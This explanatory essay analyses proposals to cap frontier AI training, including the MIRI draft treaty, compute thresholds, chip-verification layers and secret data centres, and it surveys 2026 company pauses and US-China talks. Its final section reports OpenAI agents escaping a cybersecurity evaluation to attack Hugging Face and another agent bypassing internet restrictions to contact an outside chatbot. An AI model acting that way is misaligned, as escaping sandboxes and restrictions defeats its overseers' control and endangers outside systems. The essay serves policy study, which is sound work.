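The two leading powers, the United States and China, have agreed on little that would limit their own AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and it does not restrict what either country develops. Trump also said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

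Defenders of non-proliferation can reply that it can begin before the leading states limit themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the NPT in 1968, four years before they first capped their own missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a leading state could lose control of its own AI and endanger everyone else, and keeping AI from other countries would not prevent that.

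## What would a cap or a test ban on AI development involve?

A cap or a test ban would restrict the leading developers as well as newcomers. Negotiators would first have to decide what to limit: training a model, evaluating it, deploying it or owning the chips.

A rule on deployment would let companies train any model but release it widely only after certain tests. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible requirement to measure how much a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Because the model would already exist when it was tested, its owner could use it in secret or a thief could copy it. Governments would also have to agree on the tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts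 can check independently, while there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance.

A ban on evaluations would make little sense, because developers use them to find out what a model can do. A cap on chips would affect civilian users as well as AI companies. A limit on training would apply before a dangerous model exists. Inspectors could look for large training runs, because each one occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

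### How a training run compares with a nuclear test

Like a nuclear test, a large training run is expensive and takes a long time to prepare, but it is harder to skip. South Africa built six bombs without testing any, but a company cannot obtain a new frontier model without training it or copying someone else's.

Detection is more difficult, because a training run sends out no shock wave and satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing.

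A nuclear test destroys the device, so the state gains data but still has to build and deploy weapons, which gives other governments time to react. An AI training run produces the finished model, so inspectors would need to know about a large run before it ends, and preferably before it starts.

An AI treaty could hardly ban all training the way the CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, because even a spam filter needs some training. It would need a numerical limit, like the 150-kiloton ceiling on underground nuclear tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, cite that ceiling as a precedent for their draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic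 operations (FLOP) in a training run. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### How long it takes to reach a limit

The length of a training run depends on its size and on the chips available:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An Nvidia H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 of them would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Sixteen would need about five years for a run a hundredth that size, 10²⁴ operations.

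| H100 chips | Time for 10²² operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| **1,000** | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| **10,000** | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9½ months |
| **100,000** | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴, not five, because they assume that the developer uses faster, less precise arithmetic and keeps the chips busier.

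A fixed cap allows more capable models as developers learn to train them more efficiently. The MIRI researchers use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that it halves every eight months. At the MIRI rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations to train today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over two years. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and 16 chips could train it in about a week.

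Efficiency can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Monitors might have little warning of another such invention.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored groups of chips and if models below the threshold stay harmless. Better training methods undermine both conditions. A treaty could lower its cap every year, as the MIRI draft allows, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. It could also restrict research into more efficient training, which the MIRI draft requires.

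### The MIRI draft

The draft would stop the development of superintelligence until experts knew how to build it safely, which its authors think could take decades. It sets these limits on training:

- Anyone may carry out a run of up to 10²² operations without approval.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.
- No one may carry out a run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
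- No one may add more than 10²³ operations of further training to a model that already exists.

The ceiling is deliberately lower than the amount of computation developers already use to train some models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using those models, partly because nobody can recall published weights. Scher and colleagues compare the ceiling to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the naval powers to scrap existing ships.

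Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and states outside the agreement could not buy them.

The research ban would cover better training methods, ways to spread training over many sites, and faster or more efficient chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Monitors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban,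 including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. But Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, but without it the training cap would soon lose its effect.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Any member state could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the council's approval. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which no single state can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each could still use spies and satellites to watch the other, and a refusal would look suspicious, but the inspection rules would be weakest for the two countries most able to cheat.

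Governments would normally begin enforcing the limits with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, even against states that never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but those strikes also caused inspectors to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, and neither government is likely to promise in advance not to retaliate.

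A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The NPT does not require a departing state to give up its equipment, which let North Korea leave and keep its reactor. But a state could ignore the notice period, and 100,000 chips can pass the draft's ceiling in seven hours. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could each install switches that permanently shut down the other's chips. These would carry the same risk of misuse as chips that need a supplier's authorisation.

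*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START I as perhaps the closest precedent for agreements of this type, and notes its detailed technical rules and checks. However, START I left each side with thousands of warheads, while the MIRI draft would stop all frontier training. Its authors accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and propose starting with hotlines, information exchanges and advance notice of large training runs.

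### Six layers of verification

Inspectors would have to check that declared chips are doing what their owners claim and that nobody is using undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of collecting evidence, which they call layers because each should still work if another fails.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Some features exist, but serious technical and security problems remain |
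| **Network taps** | A device copies data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work | Engineers could add sensors to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to use, but results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
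| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use, but staff may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Already in use, but other states find the evidence hard to check |

Inspectors could combine several checks. Suppose a company declares that its chips trained a small medical model. Inspectors could repeat part of the training on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Power meter readings would then help them judge whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done at the site.

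This method has the same weakness as plutonium accounting. In a year, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If inspectors can measure the total only to within 1%, they could miss 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 13 times the MIRI ceiling. They would also need other checks, such as connecting the chips with slower cables, which would hinder training more than answering questions because training requires chips to exchange far more data. That worked with the training methods of 2025, but new methods may require chips to exchange less data.

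Engineers had begun to test the power measurements by 2026. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation and data exchange, so power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a program that searches for this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the chips. The researchers had no real measurements, so they tested it on simulated data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from a real Nvidia H200 during training, question-answering and work unrelated to AI, including cases in which the operator hid training inside declared question-answering.

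Experiments on one chip and a simulated data centre don't show how well these methods would work against a government that is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could resist secret tampering by a capable state. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips.

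### Can early preparation make verification manageable?

Baker argued in 2023 that preparation could make the foreseeable problems of checking AI training no harder than those governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. He recommended that engineers develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data, and that governments set up a limited inspection system they can expand quickly if they later agree on stricter rules.

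Nuclear history supports the advice to start small. The IAEA's early inspections covered only research reactors, and later ones covered every declared nuclear plant. Baker also roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

Baker's conclusion applies only to training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that the engineering succeeds. It does not show that states would want a treaty. He noted that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority, which would make them less willing to accept costly inspections.

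*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some of the necessary methods on American chip exports. Officials could learn whether location checks work and how smugglers try to defeat them. China might not trust the results, since the United States designed the export controls to hold it back. Both governments would learn more about whether they could accept each other's inspectors by running a joint trial at one American and one Chinese data centre.

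### Secrets at risk

Companies and armed forces may object that inspectors would learn too much. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data away, and the site would log their access. The permitted runs would also be smaller than those behind today's leading models, so inspecting them would reveal less than inspecting frontier training, though an inspector could still remember a valuable technique.

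Baker replies that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly every country disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. The comparison is less reassuring in a crisis. START I let either side suspend most inspections and move its nuclear forces to safer places if it feared an attack. A state could not move a large data centre to safety, and it would already have disclosed the location.

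For military and intelligence sites, the MIRI draft allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. This would protect the secrets governments care about most, but it would also reduce scrutiny of the places where a government could most easily hide forbidden training.

### Chips that inspectors never see

A state could keep some chips off the register. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far to the company that owns them. It estimates that they could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. It describes a secret site with the power of 100,000 H100s as difficult to hide, but does not rule one out.

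Such a site would need about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellites can usually see the power lines and cooling equipment. But a state might generate the electricity secretly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much. Chips also become about 1.6 times more efficient each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing would need only about 12 megawatts. The world already had around 500 data centres larger than 10 megawatts in 2023.

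A low ceiling makes hidden chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a group of 10,000 H100s but are unsure about 1,000. At the speeds in the earlier table, 1,000 chips would reach the MIRI ceiling in 29 days while using little more than a megawatt. With a ceiling of 10²⁶, the same chips would take eight years. A higher ceiling would therefore be easier to police, but it would allow more powerful models, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

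Scher and colleagues answer that a secret project needs people as well as chips. Its researchers would have to run many experiments, and some researchers might fear superintelligence enough to report the work. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. That would help, but the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme lasted for years despite its large staff.

A developer could also link many small groups of chips that don't need to be registered. Twenty groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days if the connections between them caused no delay. The MIRI draft forbids this and limits the speed of the connections, but inspectors would not visit the sites. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. It warns that a skilled cheat might disguise the traffic.

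*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across several continents. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. If such a model learned from a trillion fragments, it would need about 6 × 10²² operations, or about 6% of the MIRI ceiling. The paper warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if methods for training across distant sites keep improving. A cap might therefore work for several years but not for the decades its supporters want. The research ban is meant to prevent these improvements, so how long the cap lasts depends on that ban, which is the hardest rule to check.

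### Restarting after a pause

Even if nobody cheats, a long pause can make a sudden restart more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem in Plan A, a proposal from the American forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and all training would take place in audited data centres.

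During the pause, both countries could keep adding chips. If each country's total computing power doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and a forbidden training run that would have taken 320 days at the start would take ten. Other governments would have far less time to notice and respond, even though neither country's models had improved.

A treaty could slow this by limiting chip production as well as training. The MIRI draft allows the council to cap the number of AI chips made each year, while letting owners replace old ones. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be a stronger measure. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject destruction because it would also end many useful services, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips well enough.

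A government could also prepare a new training run while observing the pause, as the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during a moratorium. It would need engineers, data and a plan, and a limit on operations would not restrict any of these.

### Company pauses and government talks in 2026

Several AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026, though no treaty required it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier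 training for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a wider pause, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

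These pauses were voluntary moratoria. They show that a company can stop training at short notice, but each company chose what to stop and when to start again. The companies were also responding to their own accidents, and no rival agreed to pause in return. Such an agreement would matter more for a long pause. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

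Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for wider restraint in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to placing the evaluators and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could become the kind of limited inspection system that Baker recommended, though they would have no agreed cap to enforce.

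Governments took smaller steps. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, according to Axios. Both are confidence-building measures. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, for example, the channel could help China learn that the attack was an accident, but it would not limit the training of such agents.

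The November understanding between Trump and Xi covers only the military use of AI, and its wording is uncertain. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave two versions in a television interview on 20 November. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The second version would allow a drone to choose its own target once a commander had launched the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.
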